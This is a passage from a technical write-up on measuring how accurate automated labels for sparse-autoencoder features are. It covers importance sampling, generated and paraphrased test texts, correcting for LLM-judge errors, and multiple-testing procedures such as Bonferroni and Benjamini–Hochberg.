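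2. For each neighbor, draw four pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates the target but not the neighbor, and the other activates the neighbor but not the target.
3. Give the judge the target's label and have it rate how likely the target is to fire on each text.
4. Compute the share of the 32 pairs in which the target's own text gets the higher rating.

A perfect label scores 1. A label that fits both features equally well, such as "plural nouns" for two features that respond to different plural nouns, scores about 0.5. The ratings need more than two levels, because yes-or-no ratings would often be the same for both texts.

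McCann estimates that the score takes roughly 32 times as many judge calls as a single detection score, counting a detection score as one call. Most detection tests use many more calls than that, so the difference can be much smaller in practice. The 32 pairs contain 64 texts, about a third of the 200 excerpts in the standard test that Paulo and colleagues use.

With 32 pairs, a label has to win at least 22 to do better than chance at the 5% level. Passing this test shows only that the label separates its feature from the neighbors on average. A label that separates seven neighbors perfectly and does no better than a coin flip on the eighth would still score about 0.94, even though it fits the eighth neighbor as well as its own feature. The results for each neighbor would show this, but a 5% test against one neighbor needs at least five pairs, and 32 pairs split evenly among eight neighbors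 give only four each.

McCann has not yet run the score with a judge. An alternative that needs no judge divides a label's detection score by the number of features with exactly the same label, so a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would drop to about 0.009. This penalizes accurate labels shared by features in different layers, and an explainer could avoid the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural". Automated labels are often whole sentences, which rarely match word for word even when they mean the same thing, so the adjustment would miss most overlaps among them.

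Neither score estimates label precision. The discrimination test uses only text on which the target feature or a neighbor fires, so it leaves out text that matches the label but on which none of them fires.

### Sampling unevenly and correcting for it

A checker can focus on near misses and still estimate the false-positive rate for the whole collection. In an invented example, a feature does not fire on any of a million excerpts, but a similar feature fires on 10,000 of them. The label matches 2,000 of those 10,000 but only 100 of the other 990,000.

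| | Neighbor fires | Neighbor is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts on which the feature is silent | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Of these, excerpts that match the label | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Excerpts the judge reads | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Matches the judge finds, on average | 100 | 0.05 | About 100 |

The true false-positive rate is 2,100 in a million, or 0.21%. Counting all 1,000 readings equally would give 10%, almost 50 times too high. The checker should instead weight each group by its share of the collection. The first group contributes $0.01 \times 20\% = 0.2\%$, and the second usually contributes nothing, so the estimate is usually close to 0.2%.

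This correction makes a large difference to label precision. Suppose the feature fires on 1,000 other excerpts, 900 of which match the label. The label then matches 3,000 excerpts in total, and its precision is 30%. Using the uncorrected 10% in the earlier formula would give a precision below 1%.

The same idea works when every excerpt has its own chance of selection, and statisticians call it importance sampling. Let $N$ be the number of silent excerpts, and let $y(x)$ be 1 if the label matches excerpt $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. If the checker draws excerpt $x$ with probability $s(x)$, the false-positive rate is

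$$q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x y(x) = \sum_x s(x)\,\frac{y(x)}{N s(x)}.$$

The right-hand side is the average value of $y(x)/(N s(x))$ over many draws. The checker can therefore estimate $q$ from $n$ draws, $x_1$ to $x_n$, with

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y(x_i)}{N s(x_i)}.$$

An excerpt that is ten times as likely to be in the sample counts for a tenth as much. The estimate is right on average as long as every matching excerpt has some chance of selection. If a method can never select some of them, no weighting can correct for their absence. A test that uses only hard negatives has this problem, because everything outside the chosen group has no chance of selection.

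The choice of $s$ affects how much the estimate varies from sample to sample. Its variance is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{y(x)^2}{N^2 s(x)} - q^2\right).$$

The sum is at least $q^2$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and it equals $q^2$ when $s(x)$ is proportional to $y(x)$. The ideal method would therefore draw only excerpts that match the label, and its estimate would have no random error. This requires already knowing which excerpts match, but a cheap model can estimate the probability $g(x)$ that each one does. The best choice is then to make $s(x)$ proportional to $\sqrt{g(x)}$, so an excerpt with a 1% chance of matching should be ten times as likely to be sampled as one with a 0.01% chance.

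In the invented example, reading 500 excerpts from each group gives a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points. A random sample would need about 9,100 excerpts, roughly nine times as many, to do as well. If the readings are instead divided by the square-root rule, 31% go to the first group, and a random sample would need almost eleven times as many excerpts to match the result. Most of the readings still go to the group with hardly any matches, because it is 99 times as large and each match there changes the estimate much more than a match in the first group.

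### A thirtyfold saving for image neurons

Importance sampling has worked well in a study of image models. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan et al., 2025) estimates the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept in its label. Having three people label every image in the dataset would cost about $600 for each pair of neuron and label. A small random sample often contains no image with the concept, which makes the correlation impossible to estimate.

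The method for estimating correlation is the same as above, with a different quantity in place of $y(x)$. Correlation is the average, over all images, of the neuron's activation multiplied by the concept's presence, after both are rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. The best sampling probability is proportional to the absolute value of that product. The activation can be computed directly, and the researchers used SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a piece of text, to guess whether the concept was present. They added a small constant so that every image could be selected.

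The first test used raters simulated from the dataset's own class labels, and the second used real ratings of 300 images for each of five neurons. In both tests, importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling to reach a similar error. Combining it with a better way to handle raters' mistakes cut the estimated cost of the full study from $108,000 to $720.

The saving could be smaller for SAE labels. The five neurons had clear concepts, such as "lizard", which SigLIP can easily recognize. A cheap text model may be much worse at guessing whether an excerpt matches a subtle label. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that sampling by activation alone was much better than random sampling, though not as good as using SigLIP. For an SAE feature, sampling by activation wouldn't help to find missed concepts, because every excerpt that doesn't activate the feature has an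 activation of zero and so would have the same chance of selection.

Importance sampling is also much better at estimating a false-positive rate than at guaranteeing that it is low. In the invented example, the judge will usually find no matches among the 500 excerpts from the larger group. By the rule of three, the rate in that group could still be as high as 0.6%, three times the true rate for the whole collection. A random sample of 1,000 excerpts with two matches gives about the same upper limit. A checker who needs a guarantee therefore has to read many ordinary excerpts, unless independent evidence shows that the cheap model misses very few matches.

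### New text from a language model

When text that matches a label is hard to find, a checker can have a language model write some. This avoids the base-rate problem, because the share of matching texts that activate the feature directly measures the label's precision for that kind of text. If the generated texts match the label, 28 of them are enough to tell 90% precision from 70%. Random sampling could take tens of thousands of excerpts to do the same for a rare feature.

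EleutherAI tried this with 300 labels from a GPT-2 SAE, asking a model to write ten texts per label. For a significant fraction of the labels, the new texts did not activate the feature. The labels may have left out important context, or the model may have written poor texts, and a low score could result from either.

The sensitivity study by Tian and colleagues does not use labels. For each feature, the researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples, including the ten strongest available, and had it write ten similar texts. In early trials, adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers thought some labels were too general.

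They then checked whether new texts failed to activate a feature because the model had written them poorly. Raters compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 genuine activating examples, and judged only one failed text "unrelated". With so few genuine examples, the 95% interval for the 83% runs from about 64% to 93%, but the results still make it unlikely that poor writing explains most of the failures.

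Ten texts per feature are too few to judge one feature precisely. If five of the ten activate it, the interval for its true rate is about 24% to 76%. But chance alone can't explain the study's main finding. If every feature had a true rate of 85%, only about 13 of the 1,347 features with high-scoring labels would have activated on half or fewer of their texts, but the study found 82.

The decline in sensitivity from narrower to wider Gemma SAEs also appeared in seven SAE designs trained on two language models. It remained in the Gemma SAEs after the researchers controlled for how often features fire. At a fixed width, SAEs with more features active per token had higher sensitivity.

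### Paraphrases

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly opposite conclusions with paraphrases. The researchers took texts on which a feature fired, reworded them without changing the meaning, and measured how often the feature still fired. They used TopK SAEs, which let only the $k$ highest-scoring features fire on each input. They trained these SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, running each combination three times.

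Their "rare" features stayed active on 64.5% of paraphrases when $k$ was 32, but on only 49.7% when $k$ was 128. Increasing the width from 3,072 to 12,288 features made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity rose as $k$ increased and more features were active, and fell with width.

Differences in the text may explain part of the conflict. A larger $k$ lets weaker features fire, and small changes in wording can push those below the cutoff. In one GPT-2 SAE, the features closest to the cutoff stopped firing on 94% of paraphrases, and those farthest from it on fewer than 1%. The paraphrase test includes these weak firings, while Tian and colleagues based their new texts mostly on each feature's strongest examples. The two studies also used very different widths. The largest dictionary in the paraphrase study was smaller than the smallest SAEs in the Gemma comparison,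 which had 65,000 features.

Neither study covers the rare features in large dictionaries. Huang and colleagues call a feature rare if it is active on 0.5% to 5% of the model activations they sampled, and they exclude less frequent features from their averages. A feature that fires once in 10,000 tokens is 50 times rarer than their 0.5% limit.

A paraphrase can also change what a feature responds to. A feature for the word "papers" should stop firing when the paraphrase uses "articles", and its label would still be correct. A judge therefore has to check that the paraphrase still matches the label before counting a failure to fire as evidence against it.

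Even a perfect result on paraphrases wouldn't show that label precision is high, because the paraphrases are made only from texts that activate the feature. The "harmful requests" feature from the first example fires on 90 of 180 harmful requests. It could fire on every paraphrase of those 90 and still miss the other 90 requests.

### Why generated text has no base rate

The share of generated texts that activate a feature depends on which texts the model writes. Suppose a feature labeled "watermelon" fires on every mention of watermelon in recipes but on half of the mentions elsewhere, and recipes account for 20% of all mentions in a collection. Label precision is then $0.2 \times 100\% + 0.8 \times 50\% = 60\%$. The test will give about 95% if 90% of the generated texts are recipes, and about 50% if none are.

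Importance weights can't correct for the difference between model-written texts and the collection in the usual way, because they require the probability of each text under both. A language model can calculate how likely it was to write a given sentence, but a new sentence has no known frequency in the collection. The model may also have almost no chance of writing many of the texts that people write.

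A rougher correction is to sort the generated texts into types and weight each type by its share of natural mentions, as with text from different sources. That would recover the correct 60% here, but estimating the shares requires searching for matching text, which generated text was supposed to avoid. The correction also works only for differences that someone thought to look for. If the feature's firing depends on whether the word is singular or plural, sorting the texts into recipes and everything else won't fix the estimate.

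## How do the judge's own mistakes change the numbers?

The sample sizes so far assume that the judge is always right. We can measure exactly whether a feature fires on an excerpt, but whether the excerpt matches the label is a judgment, and every judge gets some excerpts wrong. Ordinary error rates make good labels look noticeably worse than they are and prevent a judge from measuring very low false-positive rates.

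### Correcting a match rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The judge's sensitivity, $s$, is the share of matching excerpts it accepts, and its specificity, $c$, is the share of non-matching excerpts it rejects. (This has nothing to do with a feature's sensitivity to a concept.) If a share $\theta$ of the excerpts truly match the label, the judge accepts a share

$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta)(1-c).$$

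The first term counts correct acceptances and the second counts false ones. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from medicine, where it estimates how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\theta = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 accepts 80% of a feature's activating examples. The corrected recall is $0.75/0.85$, or about 0.88. The raw 80% is about 8 points too low because the judge rejects a tenth of the true matches, and there are too few non-matches for its mistaken acceptances to offset those rejections.

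The correction also increases random error, because dividing by 0.85 multiplies the variance by $1/0.85^2$, or about 1.4. This judge needs about 2.1 times as many examples as an errorless judge to estimate recall with the same precision.

A checker who ignores these errors will reject many good labels. In the earlier test requiring 24 matches in 28, a label with 90% recall passes 86% of the time with a judge that makes no errors, but only 39% of the time with this one. Even a label with perfect recall would match 29 examples in a row only 5% of the time with this judge. The checker can correct for this by setting the pass mark from the match rates this judge would report, which are 64.5% for a label with 70% recall and 81.5% for one with 90%. By the earlier formula, telling the two labels apart then takes 43 examples instead of 26.

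Judge errors also pull the balanced score toward 0.5. If the judge's error rates are the same for activating and silent excerpts, the score's distance from 0.5 is multiplied by $s+c-1$. With this judge, a perfect label would score 0.925. This makes it hard to compare labels scored by different judges.

In practice, nobody knows $s$ and $c$ exactly. A checker estimates them from a calibration set, which is a sample of excerpts that people have also judged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance:

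$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of excerpts that only the judge reads, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of matching and non-matching excerpts in the calibration set. If all three are 100, the interval for recall in the example is about 0.77 to 0.99. Even if the judge read unlimited excerpts, the interval would only narrow to 0.82 to 0.94, because the last two terms don't depend on $n$.

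When recall is high, most of the uncertainty comes from $s$, so most of the human checks in the calibration set should go to matching excerpts. The rule that Lee and colleagues derive would divide 200 checks into about 170 matching and 30 non-matching excerpts. With unlimited judge readings, this split reduces the margin of error from 6.1 to 4.8 points.

### A false-positive rate no judge can measure

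Suppose a judge correctly accepts 90% of matching excerpts and wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching ones, and a checker wants to show that a label's false-positive rate is 1 in 10,000. The judge would accept 1.009% of silent excerpts if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, compared with 1.000% if it were zero.

Telling those two rates apart would take about 8 million excerpts even if the checker knew the judge's specificity exactly. If the checker estimates the specificity from 1,000 human-checked excerpts, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, about 30 times the rate in question. If the judge reads more excerpts, the checker can measure its acceptance rate more precisely, but still can't tell how much of that rate comes from the judge's mistakes.

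The corrected estimate can be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes this problem for a model that decided whether pairs of comments in scientific reviews were similar. The model wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs (3.2%) as similar, so the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the model accepted less than 3.2% of pairs. With only 94 pairs, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

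For rare features, this makes perfect labels look very bad. If a feature fires on one excerpt in 10,000 and its label is exactly right, the measured recall with this judge will be 90% and the false-positive rate will be 1%. The earlier label with a precision of 0.9% has the same figures, so this judge's results can't distinguish the two labels.

People can get around the limit by rechecking only the excerpts that the judge accepts. Out of 33,000 silent excerpts, the judge would wrongly accept about 330. If people find that none of the accepted excerpts match, the false-positive rate is below about 1 in 9,900 with 95% confidence, allowing for the tenth of true matches that the judge misses. This works only if people almost never wrongly accept an excerpt themselves, and if the judge's sensitivity is as high for these unusual excerpts as for ordinary ones.

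### How well do judges agree with people?

Paulo and colleagues compared their automated scores with human ratings for 81 labels in 700 contexts. People rated how well a label fit each context on a four-point scale, and the researchers averaged each label's ratings over at least five contexts. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which are 1 if two scores rank the labels identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

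| Automated score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal scoring measures how much a label helps a language model predict the text. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the excerpts into lists of numbers, then measures their similarity. Both predict human ratings much less well than fuzzing and detection do. With 81 labels, the difference between fuzzing and detection could easily be due to chance.

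These correlations don't measure a judge's sensitivity or specificity, because a judge that was too lenient by the same amount on every label would still rank the labels in the same order as a perfect judge. The result may also not hold for other judges, since Paulo and colleagues found that smaller models gave lower scores. *SAEBench* cites their comparison to support its use of GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

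Agreement on individual excerpts is more informative, but it has to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) had two people and a model judge whether 150 excerpts matched their labels. The labels described experts, which are parts of a language model that process only some tokens, but the judging task was the same as for features. The two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and the model agreed with people 86% of the time. Chance alone would have produced a little over 60% agreement, because the raters gave one answer much more often than the other.

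People are therefore not an error-free standard. If the two raters made mistakes independently and equally often, 81% agreement means each was wrong about 11% of the time. Some disagreements may instead come from different readings of a vague label, like the strict and loose readings of "specifically the tight end position" described earlier. The correction formula applies only when each excerpt has a right answer, so it can't resolve these disagreements.

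*C²R* (2026) reports a much higher figure for SAE features. Three people and GPT-5-mini agreed on 97.3% of predictions about whether 30 features would fire, although their scores for the features correlated at only 0.74. The people repeated the whole process, including studying the activating examples, so the comparison does not test the judging step alone.

Judges can also get the right answer without using the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, covering 500 GPT-2 features. The software that built them highlighted an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating excerpts but only 1.9 in activating ones. A rule that was given the number of tokens highlighted in non-activating excerpts, and only counted highlighted tokens, had a balanced score of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the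 labels.

The models probably weren't exploiting this flaw, because the typical score of the one model Chen retested did not change when the flaw was removed. But a high score on such a test is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label can score higher. Chen recommends reporting the best such rule's score next to every judge's score, and checking that the judge scores no higher than that rule when labels are shuffled among features.

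### Combining several people's answers

Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how often paid raters were wrong in the study of image neurons that introduced importance sampling. In the five-neuron test, nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each image. About 13% of their answers were wrong when checked against the dataset's class labels, even though the concepts were clear.

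For a rare concept, errors at that rate produce more wrong marks than correct ones. If 10 images in 1,000 contain the concept, one rater will mark about 9 of those and 129 of the others, so 94% of the marks will be wrong.

The researchers' solution was to combine ratings with Bayes' rule. If each rater is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{odds of a match} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{\text{yes}-\text{no}},$$

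where $\pi$ is the prior probability that the image contains the concept, and the exponent is the number of yes answers minus the number of no answers. With $\eta = 0.13$ and a prior of 1%, two yes answers and one no imply only a 6% chance of a match. Three yes answers raise the chance to 75%. A majority vote would count both images as matches.

This method reached a given accuracy at about a fifth of the cost of the alternatives, but only when each image had its own prior from SigLIP, the image-and-text model that had guided the sampling. With the same 1% prior for every image, it did about as well as majority voting. Most of the saving therefore came from combining the human ratings with a cheap model's estimates.

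The choice of prior also affected the results. For one of the two image models in the main study, the best labeling method had an average correlation of 0.15 under the uniform prior and 0.24 under the SigLIP prior. The method also used SigLIP to write its labels, so the SigLIP prior could have favored it, but it ranked first under the uniform prior too.

### Ten votes from one model

Asking a judge about each excerpt several times helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A judge that interprets the word "specifically" loosely will probably do so every time.

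The design effect for excerpts from the same document also applies to votes on the same excerpt. If one judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ judges has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1+(k-1)\rho\bigr).$$

A panel of $k$ judges with error correlation $\rho$ is equivalent to $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$ independent judges, and adding judges can never raise this above $1/\rho$. Ten votes from one model with an error correlation of 0.8 would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes.

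Using different models as judges works better, but the improvement is smaller than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the standard. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on choosing the better of two responses. Neither study covered feature labels.

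| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

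When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of two judges trained the same way from different random seeds had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Less correlated panels aren't always more accurate. On one dataset, the majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of 11. On the other dataset, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

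Other studies confirm that switching judges changes the results more than rerunning the same judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated verdicts from one judge agreed 86% of the time, while verdicts from different judges agreed 76%. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, found that scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between runs of the same judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay grading, concludes that repeating the ratings makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

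When the number of judge calls is fixed, using each call on a new excerpt gives a better estimate of the match rate than judging an old excerpt again. New excerpts average out the judge's random errors just as well, and they also reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling excerpts. A second model is more useful for finding excerpts that people should check, because when two judges disagree, at least one must be wrong.

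### Correcting a large machine sample with a small human one

Prediction-powered inference combines a few human judgments with many machine judgments. A person checks $n$ excerpts, and the judge reads those and $N$ others. If the person accepts a share $\bar y$ of the $n$ excerpts, and the judge accepts shares $\hat p_n$ and $\hat p_N$ of the two groups, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda(\hat p_N - \hat p_n).$$

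The estimate starts from the human result. If the judge accepts a higher share of the large group than of the small one, the small group probably contained unusually few matches, so the estimate moves up. The weight $\lambda$ sets how far it moves. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased, because the bias affects both groups equally and cancels out.

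In an invented example, a judge reads 2,100 of a feature's activating examples, drawn at random, and a person checks 100 of them. The judge and the person both accept 79 of these 100, only the person accepts 9, only the judge accepts 1, and both reject 11. The judge accepts 79% of the other 2,000. The table compares five estimates of recall, with the person's answers taken as correct.

| Method | Estimated recall | Standard error |
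|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 examples | 0.79 | 0.009, but biased |
| Person alone, 100 examples | 0.88 | 0.032 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.87 | 0.038 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.87 | 0.032 |
| Prediction-powered, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.875 | 0.025 |

Using the judge alone gives the most precise estimate but also the least accurate. With $\lambda = 1$, the 2,000 extra machine judgments make the estimate barely more precise than the human sample alone, because the judge's errors add nearly as much variation as its correct answers remove. With $\lambda = 0.5$, which is close to the best value here, the estimate is as precise as one from about 170 human checks.

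The possible saving depends on how closely the judge's answers follow the person's. If their correlation is $\phi$, unlimited machine judgments can make each human check worth at most $1/(1-\phi^2)$ human checks without the judge. In the example, $\phi$ is 0.66, so the limit is about 1.8. The limit would be 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, but only 1.1 at 0.3. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports a similarly marginal gain on a task where a model's preferences were only weakly correlated with people's.

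Keeping the judge's probability for each answer instead of a plain yes or no may increase the correlation. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that this choice can change how efficiently human checks correct machine judgments.

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than using the human checks alone, because it uses those checks only to measure the judge's errors. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better, assuming unlimited machine judgments. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when the true rate is 50%, and at least about 0.92 when it is 88%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot responses, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

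### One calibration for many labels

Checking 100 excerpts by hand for each of a million labels would take 100 million human judgments, so most labels will have to share a calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the true match rate differs between the calibration set and the new data, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference doesn't work in that case, which gives the Rogan–Gladen correction an advantage.

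For example, in a calibration set where recall is 88%, the judge from the first example accepts 80% of excerpts, 8 points too few. For a label with 40% recall, the same judge accepts 39% of excerpts. Adding the same 8 points gives 47%, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the right answer, 40%.

But a judge's error rates probably differ between labels, since recognizing the word "papers" is easier than recognizing a harmful request. Suppose the judge's sensitivity averages 0.90 across labels but is only 0.80 for one label with perfect recall. The judge will accept 80% of that label's examples, and the shared correction will give an estimated recall of 88%. So the label in this section's first example could be perfect but hard to judge.

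*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how a shared calibration can fail. Two models answered biology questions, and a third model judged the answers. The judge's value of $s+c-1$ was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. The first model was about 5 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. The shared correction put it 33 points behind, because dividing by a small $s+c-1$ magnified the gap.

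Error rates can also differ between kinds of excerpt. A judge usually rejects random text more reliably than near misses, so a specificity measured on random text is too high for a test that uses near misses as negatives. The calibration set needs to contain the same kinds of excerpt as the test.

A reasonable compromise is to calibrate separately for groups of similar labels, such as single words, topics and abstract ideas, and to check a few labels in each group individually to see whether their error rates differ. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, the size of the calibration set, and whether different comparisons share it. If the error rates are high or vary widely, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the best result.

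## What goes wrong when a million labels are tested at once?

Suppose a checker wants labels with a recall above 80%, and that of a million labels, 700,000 have a recall of 90% and the other 300,000 are wrong, with a recall of only 80%. A test with a 5% error rate and 80% power will confirm about 560,000 of the good labels and 15,000 of the wrong ones, so about 2.6% of the confirmed labels will be wrong.

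That may be acceptable, but the figure depends on how many labels were wrong to begin with.

| Wrong labels in the million | Wrong labels confirmed | Good labels confirmed | Share of confirmed labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 15,000 | 560,000 | 2.6% |
| 500,000 | 25,000 | 400,000 | 5.9% |
| 800,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 | 20% |
| 950,000 | 47,500 | 40,000 | 54% |

The lower rows are possible if labels must have high recall to pass. The 300 highly rated neuron labels that Huang and colleagues tested had an average recall of 0.50, so requiring at least 0.8 would probably exclude most of them.

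These are worst cases because they assume every wrong label is exactly at the bar. In the earlier test, which requires 72 matches in 82, a label with 80% recall passes 4.6% of the time, but one with 70% recall passes about once in 7,800. Most of the wrong labels that pass will therefore be only slightly worse than the checker wanted.

### Allowing no mistakes at all

The strictest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of confirming even one wrong label, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. If each of a million tests has an error rate of $0.05/1{,}000{,}000$, or 5 in 100 million, the chance of any false confirmation is at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*,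 point out that the correction holds however the tests depend on each other.

The new threshold is a million times stricter, but it doesn't require a million times as many examples. It moves the pass mark from 1.645 to 5.327 standard deviations above the null rate. Putting the new number into the earlier formula, for a null rate of 0.8 and a target of 0.9, gives

$$n = \left(\frac{5.327 \times 0.4 + 0.842 \times 0.3}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 568.$$

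The formula gave 83 examples for a single label, so testing a million labels takes about seven times as many examples per label. The number per label grows slowly with the number of labels tested. A thousand labels need about 330 examples each, and the 34 million features of the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would need about 690 each.

The bell curve is least reliable this far from the mean. With the exact binomial distribution, the smallest suitable test requires 452 matches in 508 examples. A label with 80% recall passes it 4.5 times in 100 million, and one with 90% recall passes 80% of the time. The formula overestimated the number of examples needed because a sample from a label with 80% recall is less likely to have a match rate far above 80% than a symmetric bell curve predicts.

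At the Llama 70B price used earlier, 508 readings for each of a million labels would cost about $30,000, compared with $4,800 for 82 readings each. Finding the examples may be harder. For a feature that fires once in a million tokens, the checker would have to run about 508 million tokens through the model instead of 82 million.

Such a small error rate is also easy to get wrong. The Bonferroni correction allows for any dependence between labels, but it works only if each label's own error rate is right. Suppose the 508 excerpts come in pairs from 254 documents, and a label always fits both excerpts in a pair or neither. A label with 80% recall would then pass about once in 10,000 attempts, over 2,000 times more often than calculated. Among 300,000 wrong labels, about 29 would pass, although the correction was supposed to make even one unlikely.

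### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Most people who use a dictionary don't need every confirmed label to be right. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of wrong labels among those a procedure confirms, with the share counted as zero if it confirms none. Grosso and colleagues recommend controlling the FDR when screening many candidates for further study, and the family-wise error rate when making a final claim of discovery.

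The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure, published in 1995. It uses each label's p-value, the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the label's recall were exactly at the null rate. To keep the FDR at or below $\alpha$ for $K$ labels, the checker does the following:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank $k$ with $k\alpha/K$.
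3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below this limit.
4. Confirm that label and every label ranked above it.

Here is the procedure for ten invented p-values and an FDR of 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? | Confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
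| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.030 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.190 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.780 | 0.050 | No | No |

The procedure confirms every label up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit. Here that is the sixth, so it confirms six labels, including the fourth, which missed its own limit. Bonferroni would confirm the two labels with p-values of at most 0.005, and an uncorrected 5% test would confirm seven.

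The limits come from an estimate of the share of confirmed labels that are wrong. If all ten labels were wrong, we would expect about $10 \times 0.028 = 0.28$ of them to have p-values of 0.028 or less. Six labels do, so wrong labels should make up at most about $0.28/6$, or 4.7%, of those confirmed. The procedure selects the longest list for which this estimate is at most 5%.

In the example with a million labels and 82 examples each, BH would raise the pass mark from 72 to 73. The estimated share of wrong labels among those that pass is 7.9% at 72, which is too high, and 4.6% at 73. With the mark at 73, about 488,000 good labels and 6,800 wrong ones would pass.

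### How many labels were good to begin with

Only 1.4% of those confirmed labels are wrong, well below the 5% that BH allows. BH is too cautious here because it estimates errors as if all million labels might be wrong, when only 300,000 are. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) gives the exact bound. If $K_0$ of the $K$ labels are wrong and the tests are independent, the FDR is at most $\alpha K_0/K$, which here is 1.5%.

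A checker who knew that 30% of the labels were wrong could run BH at $0.05/0.3$, or about 17%, and still keep the FDR under 5%. The pass mark would drop to 71, below that of the uncorrected test. About 619,000 good labels would pass, and 3.9% of the confirmed labels would be wrong. If most labels are good, an uncorrected 5% test can be stricter than a 5% FDR requires, so correcting for a million tests doesn't always make the standard stricter.

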